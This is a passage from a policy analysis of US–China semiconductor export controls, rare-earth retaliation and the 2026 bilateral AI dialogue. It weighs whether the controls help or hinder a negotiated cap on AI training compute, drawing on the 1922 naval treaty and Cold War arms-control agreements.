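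Chip sales are harder to exchange in this way, because Washington cannot take back what Nvidia has delivered. That probably helps explain why the truce covers the Affiliates Rule, design software and jet engines but not Blackwell chips. Of the older controls, those on memory and on servicing chipmaking machines would fit the pattern best.

The threat of mineral controls has only partly restrained Washington. The Affiliates Rule has stayed on hold for more than a year, but Washington announced the rule on rented chips 11 days before the gallium suspension was due to lapse. Beijing still extended the suspension. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said that China was keeping the chip dispute separate from the truce, and that it "retains a re-escalation switch" in case the next American move goes further. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the commerce ministry, said that Beijing was being patient while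 Washington decided what to do. Both spoke to Bloomberg for an article that The Straits Times ran as *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. According to the article, Xi also wants calm relations before a party congress in 2027.

Beijing also loses little by waiting, because the American rule will not have its full effect until after Trump and Xi meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December and the truce runs out in January. BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 18 January 2027, according to The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), and existing operators have until mid-February to get a licence.

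Like the chip controls, the mineral controls encourage the other side to find substitutes. The German investor article *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026) reports that American officials have been urging other large economies to diversify away from Chinese minerals, and that American defence contractors may no longer buy Chinese magnets from January 2027. China has also begun to restrict finished goods. Exporters of certain walking robots and their key parts will need licences from 29 December, according to the same article.

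Under a cap, China's control of minerals would be more useful for bargaining than for responding to cheating. In the earlier example, a secret American run of 10^27 FLOP takes 62 days. Stocks of rare earths could keep most American factories working for much of that time, and a government that expected to gain a decisive AI system might accept the losses that followed. The threat of cutting off supplies would be more effective against slower violations, such as adding chips beyond an agreed total.

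### Finished chips, inputs or an end to the restrictions

Beijing does not seem to have mainly wanted finished chips. The published record contains no request for Blackwell processors, and Beijing kept out most of the permitted H20 and H200 chips. But its protest over rented chips suggests that it did value access to advanced compute. The Institute for Progress had forecast that data centres abroad would supply nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027. Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* cites a person familiar with Moonshot, one of China's leading AI developers, who said the company might need more than a year between major models, instead of about six months, if it lost all access to those data centres.

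Beijing therefore seems to value American compute as long as it does not take Huawei's customers in China. Chips rented in Malaysia can train Chinese models while reducing demand for Huawei's chips less directly than imports would. This would explain why Beijing threatens retaliation when Washington restricts rented chips, but itself restricts imports of chips that Washington permits.

The case that China puts memory and equipment first depends heavily on the August 2025 request. That priority fits Beijing's efforts to build a domestic chip industry, and it explains the coolness towards the H20 and H200 better than any other motive. But the published outcomes of the later talks do not mention memory, and none of the rounds produced a published request for EUV machines. Either Beijing values these things less than the request suggests, or it raises them only in private, or it has concluded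 that Washington will not discuss them. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University gave some support to the last explanation when he told Bloomberg after Shenzhen that the summits would not change America's basic choice to compete with China, and that Chinese people should not have "excessive illusions" about them.

In public, Chinese officials object to the restrictions in principle. According to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), the foreign ministry called the November rule economic coercion and an unjustified suppression of China's high-tech industries. In December the commerce ministry called on Washington to stop all unilateral restrictions against China. These statements are easy to make, and Beijing's conduct does not match them. It runs a growing export licensing system itself and has repeatedly agreed to truces that leave the American controls of 2022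 to 2024 unchanged, so it is unlikely to insist, as a minimum, that Washington give up export restrictions in principle.

In practice, China has traded minerals and suspended retaliation for relief from the newest American restrictions. It regained access to chip design software this way in July 2025 and held off the Affiliates Rule in November. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, likewise thinks that China's urgent need is to stop the spiral of additional controls. If she is right, Beijing might value a promise from Washington to add no further controls more than the removal of any one existing control, and the United States would give up much less by making that promise than by selling Blackwell chips.

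A promise not to add new controls might not be enough to win China's agreement to a cap. In the trade talks, China mostly gave up measures it had created for bargaining. A cap would require it to admit inspectors and limit its own laboratories, and the promise would leave it as exposed to a fast American breakout as it is now. It would probably ask for more, and its request for memory is the best indication of what that would be. If Washington softened the rule on rented chips in return for a longer suspension of the mineral controls, in Miami or before 10 January, it would follow the pattern of London and Busan. A Chinese demand in Miami for memory or equipment would be new, and would show more clearly than anything so far what Beijing wants changed in the older controls.

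## Whether the controls have made China less willing to negotiate on AI

China's trade concessions have required it to disclose little, but a cap on compute would require it to discuss its most advanced AI work with Washington and let foreigners check what it said. Many critics believe the controls have made China less willing to do this. In their view, Chinese leaders take the controls as proof that the United States wants to hold China back, suspect that American proposals on AI safety have the same purpose, and so refuse to disclose what inspectors would need to know, such as how many chips China has and where they are.

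Many defenders of the controls argue the opposite, that a chip shortage gives Beijing a reason to bargain. Both could be partly true, because a government can distrust a rival and still want something from it.

### The case that controls destroy trust

The critics' best evidence of American intentions is a speech on technology policy that President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, gave on 16 September 2022, three weeks before the first chip rules. He said the United States had previously tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its rivals, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips.

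In April 2023, Sullivan denied that the controls were a technology blockade and called them narrow measures aimed at military threats. But in December 2024, BIS said that one of its aims was to slow the growth of an independent Chinese chip industry. Chinese officials could reasonably give more weight to Sullivan's 2022 speech than to his later denial.

China began tying AI governance to the controls early on. On 18 October 2023, a day after BIS tightened its chip thresholds, Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative. The initiative supports cooperation on AI risks but opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. China had surely drafted most of this before the thresholds changed, so it was responding to the controls in general.

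The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. American officials said they had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese foreign ministry said its delegation had taken a stern position on American "restrictions and suppression" in the field. This is the clearest case of Chinese officials bringing the controls into a conversation about AI risk. China attended even though Washington had revoked licences to supply Huawei a week earlier and announced higher tariffs on Chinese chips on the day of the talks. The two delegations did not meet again before Biden left office.

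Paul Triolo makes the trust argument most fully in *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a mid-2025 article in The Cairo Review. He argues that US policy has blocked an international system for AI safety and will continue to, because no set of rules can work without the Chinese government and Chinese companies. By his account, researchers first proposed governing compute to prevent anyone from misusing AI, and American officials then turned the idea against China. If he is right, Chinese officials have good reason to be wary of a compute cap, because it comes from the same ideas as the controls.

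Triolo also describes a more practical obstacle, which is that Washington has blacklisted several leading Chinese AI organisations, making it harder for them to take part in international conferences. One of them, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, helped host a meeting of Chinese and Western scientists on AI dangers in March 2024, and BIS added it to the Entity List a year later. The list restricts exports and does not forbid contact, but lawyers at Western universities and companies tend to advise keeping a distance from anyone on it. This can reduce contact between safety researchers even if nobody in Beijing changes their mind about American motives.

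Triolo works for DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, a consultancy that advises companies on China. Such companies often lose business because of the controls. His argument does not depend on his employer's interest, but some of his evidence is weak. For example, he reports that no leading Chinese AI company attended a 2025 safety meeting in Singapore, but he does not show that the controls kept them away. He also acknowledges that the Chinese government's position on these questions was unclear.

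### Two cases of linkage

In July 2024 China suspended its talks with the United States on nuclear arms control and non-proliferation, which had begun only the previous November. The foreign ministry blamed continued American arms sales to Taiwan, which it said had damaged the political conditions for talks. China was therefore willing to stop talks on catastrophic risk because of a separate dispute, and a new chip rule could in principle lead it to do the same with AI talks. But Beijing treats Taiwan as a question of sovereignty, and it has not broken off any official AI talks over chips.

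China's hostile response in September 2026 to the slowdown plan of Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, comes closest to fitting the critics' account. The plan combined a safety proposal with a call to keep chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and both the commerce ministry and the commentator Xiang Ligang treated the two as parts of one plan.

This exchange does not show how Beijing would have answered the same proposal without the controls. Chinese officials also had a reason to refuse that was unrelated to trust, since China is behind in compute and wants AI for economic growth. Gao Wen's remark in December that development is paramount fits that explanation better. If Beijing simply wanted to keep building AI, the controls would be a convenient reason to give in public.

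China Daily, a state newspaper, made the complaint about trust in an editorial on 12 November 2026. It said that Washington was contradicting itself by calling for cooperation on AI while restricting high-tech exports to China. The editorial still recommended more dialogue, with cooperation as the main element of the relationship and competition kept within limits. Similarly, the Chinese delegation in Geneva complained about the controls but stayed for the talks.

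### The case that controls create leverage

The opposing argument starts from the same grievance. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, handled technology policy at the White House in 2025. In *AI and the American Dream*, testimony to a Senate committee, Feith (2026) listed Chinese executives' complaints about compute shortages, Beijing's protests and the effort that goes into smuggling, and called them "signs of a policy that is biting". If he is right, Washington could offer China something it wants in negotiations.

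Feith did not argue that Washington should trade it. He wants the controls to preserve an American lead, and he urged Congress to write several of them into law, which would make them harder for a president to offer in a negotiation. The conservative think tank American Compass goes further in *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook*. It would ban all sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, because it considers the line between civilian and military AI effectively meaningless. On that view, no concession on chips could be safe to offer in a negotiation.

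Amodei is one of the few prominent defenders of the controls who has tied them to an eventual bargain. In a 2024 essay, which Triolo quotes at length, he proposed that a coalition of democracies block rivals' access to chips and chipmaking equipment while it builds a military advantage. The coalition would offer to share the benefits of AI with countries that joined it, and would isolate its worst adversaries until they were "better off taking the same bargain as the rest of the world", which meant giving up competing with the coalition.

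Amodei's plan uses this leverage to get the rival to stop competing while the coalition keeps its lead, whereas a joint cap would hold both countries to the same limit. Triolo reads the passage as aimed at China, and a Chinese official who read it that way would probably see less reason to negotiate. Triolo also points out that in 2017 Amodei warned that a race between the two countries could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes to happen".

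Amodei's September 2026 essay comes closer to proposing a mutual agreement, since it would have American companies slow down too. Anthropic's May 2026 paper on the United States and China in 2028 also supports the controls. The company has a commercial interest in weaker Chinese competitors. It is also unusually open to Chinese distrust because Tarun Chhabra, who testified for it in favour of the controls in 2025, had been one of the two leaders of the American delegation in Geneva. Chinese officials who met him there to discuss AI risk could later read his case for keeping chips from China.

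The export controls could give Washington leverage to reach an AI agreement only if Beijing wanted the restricted goods badly enough and believed that accepting limits on AI was the only way to get them. There is good evidence that Chinese companies want American compute, but almost no evidence that Washington has ever offered it in return for limits on AI. When President Trump approved sales of the H200 chip to China, he asked for money rather than limits on AI.

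Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) criticises Washington's inconsistency on chips, saying that it relaxed the rules on some while Congress pushed to tighten them, which left partners such as the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan unable to plan. It also expects chips to matter less because developers are finding ways to improve models without more compute, which would weaken chip-based leverage over time. Despite its title, the article barely discusses how China would respond to an offer.

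Chatham House's alternative shows how the trust problem could arise even among people who want broader rules. The article suggests adding limits on training compute, on the use of finished models and on cloud access, because adversaries would find it harder to get around all of these at once. A limit on training compute is also the core of a joint cap. A Chinese reader would see the article recommend this limit as a better way to restrict America's adversaries, and the critics say Beijing suspects that is its purpose.

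### What China agreed to while the controls were in force

Since 2023, China's participation in discussions on AI has not consistently stopped or declined after new US restrictions, which suggests that the controls have not made it completely unwilling to discuss AI.

| Date | American action | What China did in AI or arms-control talks |
|---|---|---|
| October–November 2023 | Tightened the chip thresholds | Signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety two weeks later, then agreed with Biden to hold AI talks |
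| May 2024 | Revoked licences to supply Huawei and announced higher tariffs on Chinese chips | Attended the Geneva talks and protested there |
| July 2024 | Continued arms sales to Taiwan | Suspended nuclear arms-control talks |
| November 2024 | Ordered TSMC to stop shipping advanced AI chips to Chinese customers | Agreed that humans must control decisions to use nuclear weapons |
| September 2026 | Kept the main controls while licensing some H200 sales | Held a first session of a new AI dialogue and agreed on an incident channel |
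| November 2026 | Restricted large-scale renting of chips | Threatened countermeasures, but Xi called for coordination on AI safety three days later |

Biden and Xi made the nuclear statement at a meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, days after the order to TSMC. China's nuclear consultations with the United States were still suspended at the time. Xi was therefore willing to make a joint statement about AI and nuclear weapons while refusing the regular meetings in which officials would have discussed either country's forces. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report, describes the statement as the precedent for the understanding on military AI that Trump and Xi reached in 2026.

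China has also negotiated on AI with one of the countries that apply the equipment controls. In November 2026 the Chinese and Dutch foreign ministers issued a joint statement supporting international rules on military AI and continued talks on export controls, according to the Egyptian news site El Balad, citing the South China Morning Post. The Dutch minister also said that export controls were his own government's decision, and he opposed an American bill that would tighten them. Beijing may therefore have agreed to the statement more in the hope of separating the Dutch from Washington than out of trust in countries that restrict sales to it.

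Triolo predicted that American policy would preclude progress, and these cases are enough to reject the strongest version of that claim. His first recommendation was a bilateral mechanism for discussing AI. China and the United States created one a little over a year later, while the controls on Blackwell chips, memory and equipment were still in force.

Triolo could answer that Washington had by then partly followed his suggestion to build confidence by reducing controls on some technologies, such as chips for running trained models. But Beijing kept out most of the H20 and H200 chips that Washington then allowed, so it is hard to argue that allowing them earned its goodwill.

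The record does not support the leverage argument either. China joined talks soon after several new restrictions, but each of its agreements with Washington on AI came at or around a meeting between the two presidents. Leaders want something to announce at a summit, and a statement that humans should control AI is easy to agree on, so summits would explain the timing even if the controls had no effect on it. Garcia Herrero, the Natixis economist, makes a narrower argument for leverage in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. She thinks Chinese officials see divisions in the administration behind the latest curbs and so have a reason to stay close to the president himself. That would explain Xi's warmth in Shenzhen, but it gives Beijing no reason to accept limits on AI.

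### What the 2026 dialogue covers

The dialogue began during the trade talks of 20 to 23 September. China's commerce ministry called it the first AI dialogue held under the economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). He Lifeng and Scott Bessent, who lead the trade talks, also led the dialogue. Diplomats and White House national security staff had conducted the AI talks in Geneva two years earlier.

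The change makes it easier to link AI with chips, because the officials who discuss AI risk are now the ones who bargain over tariffs and rare earths. Either government could trade a concession on one subject for one on another. The change also exposes the AI talks to any collapse of the trade truce. The Straits Times reports that Bessent's department helped draft the November rule on rented chips, so Chinese officials now discuss AI safety with a man whose department is also tightening the controls, which is the concern in the trust argument.

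After Xi's visit to the White House, the American government announced that the two countries would use the dialogue to exchange views on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and would have a channel for contacting each other when incidents occurred. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, notes that the White House did not define an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

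Bessent gave more detail in a New York speech on 10 November to the National Committee on US-China Relations. He said he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He wanted to prevent misunderstandings between the two systems, but warned against illusions about their differences. At the same event, the Chinese ambassador, Xie Feng, called for cooperation to be the main theme of relations, according to ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商"超级智能"* (2026). Six days later, Washington published the rule on rented chips.

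The rule did not stop Xi from raising AI with Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), he called for closer communication on AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. In the same article, He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, said the United States had introduced "negative factors" and needed to take concrete steps to deal with them. He was talking about economic relations and did not suggest that China should stop discussing AI. Global Times is a state newspaper that rarely prints Chinese analysts who depart far from official policy, so his view is best read as an indication of Beijing's line.

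Bessent told CNBC the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement. Centrum.cz notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions human control of AI but no limit on military systems. It also raises the question of whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. The understanding is broader than the 2024 nuclear statement but has a weaker basis, because both governments published the 2024 commitment.

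The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that both governments had confirmed a further session of the dialogue for 27 November and that their teams had been working out the agenda. It is not clear whether the session took place.

None of the published subjects concerns compute. The two governments have not said they will discuss the size of training runs, the number of chips each country has or the export controls, and they would need to discuss all three to agree on a cap. Exchanging methods for testing models could still help, because a cap enforced by tests of what AI systems can do would need methods that both sides accept.

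In Caixin, a Chinese business magazine, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri proposed that the dialogue next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Shared duties of this kind would go further than an exchange of views but would not require either government to admit inspectors. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, says in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the two sides may prefer to build trust on something easier, such as farm trade, before they turn to AI and chips.

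### Willingness to talk and willingness to admit inspectors

China's willingness to talk is weak evidence of whether it would accept a cap, because it gives up almost nothing by talking. As an invented example, suppose China would join a non-binding statement on AI with 90% probability if the controls had done no damage to trust, and with 80% probability if they had done serious damage. Each statement it joins then raises the odds of no damage by a factor of only 1.125 (0.9 ÷ 0.8). Four statements would raise them by a factor of 1.6 even if they were independent, which statements at successive summits are not. Now suppose China would let foreign inspectors into one data centre with 50% probability if there had been no damage, and with 10% probability if the damage had been serious. Doing so would raise the odds by a factor of five.

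No such act has taken place, and there is no public sign that Washington has asked for one. So the last step of the critics' claim, that distrust makes China withhold the information a cap needs, is untested. The nearest evidence is the suspended nuclear talks, and it is mixed. China cut off an exchange of information for political reasons, but it had avoided openness about its nuclear forces long before the chip controls. It has never published how many warheads it has, and in 2020 it refused to join American and Russian arms-control talks, saying its arsenal was far smaller. A weaker country often has reason to hide how weak it is, whatever it thinks of the other side's motives.

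The controls probably make that reluctance worse. Under a cap, China would have to declare its chips, including the smuggled ones that may make up a third of its compute. BIS could use a full list to identify buyers who had evaded its rules, and might be able to trace their suppliers. It could then add the companies to the Entity List, and American prosecutors could pursue the smugglers. Even a Chinese government that fully trusted American intentions on AI safety would hesitate to hand over such a list while the controls were in force. An agreement would have to address this, for instance by forbidding the use of inspection data to enforce export controls.

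Washington's own opposition to international control of AI also limits what the talks can show about China's willingness to negotiate. Stan reports that Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote after the September agreement that dialogue could not be allowed to "drift toward global governance", and that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme of control". In Shenzhen, Trump repeated his opposition to anything that would control or stifle the technology. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* found that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance with the military understanding. If the dialogue includes no inspections, the reason may be that the Americans do not want them either.

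Abiri (2025), who teaches at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that officials and companies in both countries use the idea of an AI race to resist regulation, and that this reduces international coordination to "toothless declarations". The 2026 dialogue fits that description well so far. On his account, the export controls are one product of thinking about AI as a race, so lifting them would not by itself make either side ready to accept inspection, because companies would still argue that rules at home help the rival abroad.

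Abiri also argues that the race is not worth running because leads do not last. He cites figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. Short-lived leads would weaken the case for the controls as well as the case against regulation. But the figures compare released models on tests, and Chinese companies can partly close such a gap by copying, so this comparison is weak evidence of who could train a much larger model first.

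China's response to a specific request from Washington would be better evidence for choosing between the trust and leverage arguments. Washington could ask for something small that requires real disclosure, such as a joint test of one model from each country or a declaration of one data centre, and offer in return to let that centre buy licensed chips. A refusal that cited the controls would support the trust argument, while acceptance in order to get the chips would support the leverage argument. The incident channel may provide an easier test, since a government that reports a serious failure at one of its own laboratories gives its rival information it would normally hide.

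## Earlier agreements made while an embargo or an unequal limit stayed in force

Rival governments have agreed to limit their weapons even while one of them kept a larger quota or an embargo against the other. In 1922 Japan accepted a smaller battle fleet than the United States and Britain. In the 1970s the Soviet Union signed agreements on nuclear missiles while the West restricted its access to technology, and in 2015 Iran limited its nuclear programme in return for the lifting of some sanctions. Companies buy AI chips by the million for ordinary business, unlike battleships, missiles or enriched uranium, but these cases are still the best evidence of what a weaker power asks for when it signs such an agreement and why the agreement fails.

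### Japan and the naval ratio

After the First World War, the United States and Japan kept building battleships under their wartime programmes, and Britain felt obliged to match them. Charles Evans Hughes, the US secretary of state, opened a conference in Washington in November 1921 by proposing a ten-year halt to construction, the scrapping of many ships and a fixed ratio between the fleets. The resulting treaty, printed in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922), allowed the United States and the British Empire 525,000 tons each of capital ships (battleships and other very large warships) and Japan 315,000 tons, a ratio of 5:5:3. It applied the same ratio to aircraft carriers but set no total for smaller warships such as cruisers.

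Japan's navy had wanted 70% of the American tonnage because its planners calculated that they needed at least that much to win a war in the western Pacific. American planners had reached a similar figure, so they insisted on 60%, as the historian Tadashi Nakatani explains in 1914-1918-online's *Washington Conference 1921-1922* (2021). The Japanese delegation also claimed that its existing fleet was already 70.5% as strong as the American one. According to the treaty's lists, the ten ships that Japan kept amounted to 60% of the tonnage that the United States kept at first.

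According to Pell's *Memorandum of Conversation*, an American official read the minutes of the talks aloud at a meeting in 1936. In the minutes, Japan's chief delegate, Admiral Tomosaburo Kato, said that if he conceded 60%, he did not know "by what arguments could he justify it to his own people". He said that news of American fortifications on Pacific islands always alarmed the Japanese public. In return for the concession, he suggested that the United States stop adding to its bases at Guam, the Philippines and Hawaii, and Japan would do the same on Formosa (now Taiwan) and some smaller islands.

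Hughes first suggested that either country could fortify its islands if it notified the other, which could then leave the whole naval agreement. He later said he might consider Kato's freeze if Japan accepted the naval ratio and a separate treaty on Pacific possessions. Article XIX of the final treaty froze fortifications and naval bases across much of the western Pacific. It exempted Hawaii, and its boundary left Britain free to build a base at Singapore.

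Without bases nearby, an American fleet would have had great difficulty fighting close to Japan. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* concludes that the bargain gave Japan naval dominance in the western Pacific despite its smaller fleet. Hughes saw this as a small concession because he believed Congress would never pay for major bases in Guam and the Philippines in peacetime. Japan also avoided an expensive race against a richer country, and its prime minister, Takahashi Korekiyo, told parliament that the treaty would let him cut military spending.

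American codebreakers were reading Japan's cables, which confirmed press reports about the terms on which Tokyo would accept 60%, according to Roger Dingman's history for the U.S. Naval Institute. Hughes therefore had good evidence of Japan's minimum terms. That advantage would be hard to repeat, so Washington might have to guess at Beijing's minimum terms.

### How the naval treaty ended

The admirals who had wanted 70% never accepted the ratio. Kato became prime minister and supported the officers who defended the treaty, but he died in 1923. Another admiral, Kanji Kato, who had sworn that "war with America starts today!" when Japan accepted 60%, then organised the treaty's opponents.

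A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, allowed Japan almost 70% of American strength in smaller warships overall but little more than 60% in heavy cruisers, the type that admirals in both countries considered essential. Prime Minister Osachi Hamaguchi needed the emperor's help to get it approved. Six weeks after the approval a gunman shot him, and he died of the wound the next year. His opponents in the navy gradually forced the treaty's supporters out of influential posts.

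By early 1934 Japan's foreign minister, Koki Hirota, was telling parliament that he doubted whether it was rational to limit navies by ratio at all, according to an American telegram published by the State Department. On 29 December Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty. In the note he delivered, *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, Ambassador Saito said that Tokyo wanted to end the ratio system and had asked the other powers to give notice jointly, but they had declined. Japan then demanded an equal upper limit for all three navies. Its delegates walked out of the next conference in January 1936, and the treaty expired at the end of that year.

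Resentment of the ratio was only part of the reason. Japan had invaded Manchuria and left the League of Nations, and governments that had cut naval spending in the 1920s to help their economies were now increasing it for the same purpose. The ratio still gave the treaty's opponents a simple grievance. Navies had by then become "measuring sticks of safety and status", in the words of the U.S. Naval Institute history, and the freeze on bases could not resolve a grievance about status.

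The compensation ended with the rest of the bargain. In 1936 Britain suggested renewing only Article XIX. According to Pell's memorandum, American officials refused because the freeze had been a concession to Japan within a wider settlement that Japan had since left. The army's representative added that the Philippines could not be defended anyway.

### What the naval treaty suggests about a compute cap

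Japan accepted an openly unequal limit because Washington reduced the danger it created. For China, the corresponding danger is a secret American training run, so the nearest equivalent to Article XIX's base freeze would be close inspection of American data centres or a cut in the American chip stock. Either would probably be a much larger concession for Washington than the base freeze was for Hughes.

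Article XIX also left existing bases in place and forbade new ones. Its closest counterpart in export policy is a promise to add no further controls. Some observers already think Beijing wants such a promise more than the removal of any single control. A weaker version, based on Hughes's rejected plan, would let Washington tighten its controls, but China could then leave the cap.

The Washington Naval Treaty differs greatly from a cap on AI compute. Its 5:5:3 ratio, applied to America's 10.7 million H100-equivalents, would allow China about 6.4 million, more than four times its assumed stock. Keeping the present ratio would limit China to 14% of the American total, which Beijing would find much harder to defend at home than 60%. Japan could also build every ship the treaty allowed it, whereas export controls could keep China from reaching its limit.

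The naval treaty also gave the other powers more time to respond than a compute cap might. A country leaving the treaty had to give two years' notice, and Japan's next class of battleships took about four years to build, so the other powers could see that the treaty was ending and build in response. A two-year notice period in a compute cap would help only if governments observed it, since China could openly complete a training run on its existing chips in as little as three weeks.

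Costlow (2022), in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary*, is more sceptical about the treaty. He argues that arms control usually endorses decisions governments have already made at home, and that the three main naval powers had already turned towards limits. On that reading, the ratio and the base freeze mattered less than a shared wish to cut spending. Neither Washington nor Beijing has shown a similar wish to cut spending on AI, so an exchange of concessions might not be enough.

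### Missile limits and the Western embargo

The Soviet case is the closest parallel to keeping the controls, because an embargo on technology stayed in force while the agreements were made. The United States and its allies created the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) in 1949 to agree on what they would refuse to sell to communist countries. *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a 1979 chapter by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, describes CoCom as an informal organisation. Its members included Japan and most NATO countries. By 1990 CoCom's list covered products such as computers, machine tools and electronic equipment, according to the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that opposed weakening it.

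President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed two agreements in Moscow in May 1972. One limited defences against ballistic missiles. The other froze each country's long-range missile launchers for five years at the number it had already built or begun. The Soviet Union could keep about 1,600 land-based launchers and the United States 1,054, and the Soviet Union also had the higher limit for missiles on submarines. American bombers and multiple-warhead missiles made up for the difference.

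In response to this inequality, Senator Henry Jackson persuaded Congress to ask that no future treaty leave the United States with lower limits than the Soviet Union. The next agreement, signed in Vienna in June 1979, limited each country to a total of 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, which was to fall to 2,250. Congress could react similarly to a cap on growth that let China add chips faster than the United States, even if the American stock remained several times larger.

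The 1979 treaty never entered into force. After Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan, President Carter asked the Senate to postpone its vote on ratification. Both governments mostly kept to the limits until 1986, when President Reagan abandoned them. The general decline in relations therefore harmed the agreements, and CoCom was at most a small part of that decline.

Moscow did gain some access to Western technology in these years. According to the Heritage Foundation paper *Staunching the Technology Flow to Moscow*, Washington relaxed its export laws and their administration in the 1970s to encourage trade. CoCom's members also approved exceptions to the embargo, including sales of computers. In 1972 the US government licensed the sale of 164 precision grinding machines for making tiny ball bearings. Critics later claimed that the machines helped the Soviet Union build more accurate missiles,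 though other analysts doubted that they made much difference. The dispute resembles the present one over older lithography machines, which China could use to make ordinary chips or AI chips.

### The attempt to trade technology and credit for emigration

Economic concessions accompanied the 1972 summit. According to a Congressional Research Service report (1973), the leaders' discussions linked diplomacy and economics. In October 1972 the two governments signed a trade agreement under which the United States would charge the same tariffs on Soviet goods as on goods from most other countries. The Soviet Union also wanted cheap loans from the Export-Import Bank, a US government agency that finances American exports.

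Congress had to approve the lower tariffs, and Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik proposed to withhold them, along with the loans, from communist countries that restricted emigration. Their main concern was Soviet Jews, from whom Moscow had begun to demand a heavy exit tax. Soviet leaders at first warned that the amendment would increase anti-Semitism, then offered exemptions from the tax, and finally put the tax aside, according to the encyclopedia article *Jackson-Vanik Agreement*. In October 1974 the secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, reached an informal agreement with Jackson. In earlier years he had not had to bargain with a senator over what Moscow would do, according to the State Department's history of the period.

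The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, objected in a letter he gave Kissinger on 26 October. The Soviet news agency published it on 18 December, while Congress was still debating the trade bill. A Soviet record held by the University of Maryland (1974) describes Kissinger's anger when an aide brought him the text at breakfast with the record's author. Kissinger complained that Moscow should have warned him and that publication could cause the bill to fail. Congress passed it anyway, but on 14 January 1975 Kissinger announced that the Soviet Union would not bring the trade agreement into force.

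Observers disagreed about which condition Moscow had rejected. Congress had also limited Export-Import Bank credits to $300 million over four years unless it approved more, according to JTA's *Drive Under Way to Change U.S. Law on Soviet Trade*. More than 100 Soviet Jews signed a letter that blamed the credit limit and said the emigration clause had nothing to do with Moscow's decision, according to JTA's *100 Soviet Jews Say Repudiation of Trade Pact with U.S*. The signatories wanted to keep the clause, so they had a reason to blame the limit instead. Both conditions probably mattered, since the clause required Moscow to accept public American supervision of its internal affairs and the credit limit reduced what it would get in return.

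A bargain over chips could fail in the same way. If Congress lifted some controls only on condition that Beijing changed its conduct in Xinjiang or Hong Kong, Chinese leaders might refuse chips they wanted. A condition about AI itself, such as inspections, would be easier for them to defend at home because the United States would accept it too.

### Whether Moscow made ending CoCom a condition

Soviet leaders signed the 1972 and 1979 agreements while CoCom was in force, and the published terms contain no promise to end or relax it. Private demands could have gone unrecorded, but the events of January 1975 are good evidence that Moscow kept arms control separate from trade. Moscow rejected a trade agreement that month after spending more than two years on it, yet negotiations on strategic arms continued. The State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1969–1976, Volume XVI,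 Soviet Union* (2012) covers those negotiations separately, after the trade dispute. The Soviet news agency even expressed hope that normal commercial relations were still possible, according to JTA's *Jewish Leaders Dismayed*.

The Soviet Union also signed later agreements while the embargo was in force. Mikhail Gorbachev's government complained about the embargo in the late 1980s, but he signed a treaty banning medium-range missiles in 1987 and another reducing long-range ones in 1991. CoCom ended in 1994, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

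This history shows that a cap can coexist with an embargo that does not restrict the supply of the capped item, so it only partly helps supporters of export controls who might cite it. The agreements limited missiles, which the Soviet Union designed and built itself and had no wish to buy from the United States. In 1972 it had more land-based launchers than the United States. The CoCom embargo made Soviet computers and machine tools worse, but it did not stop the country from reaching its limits. American chip controls cover the product that a cap on AI compute would count.

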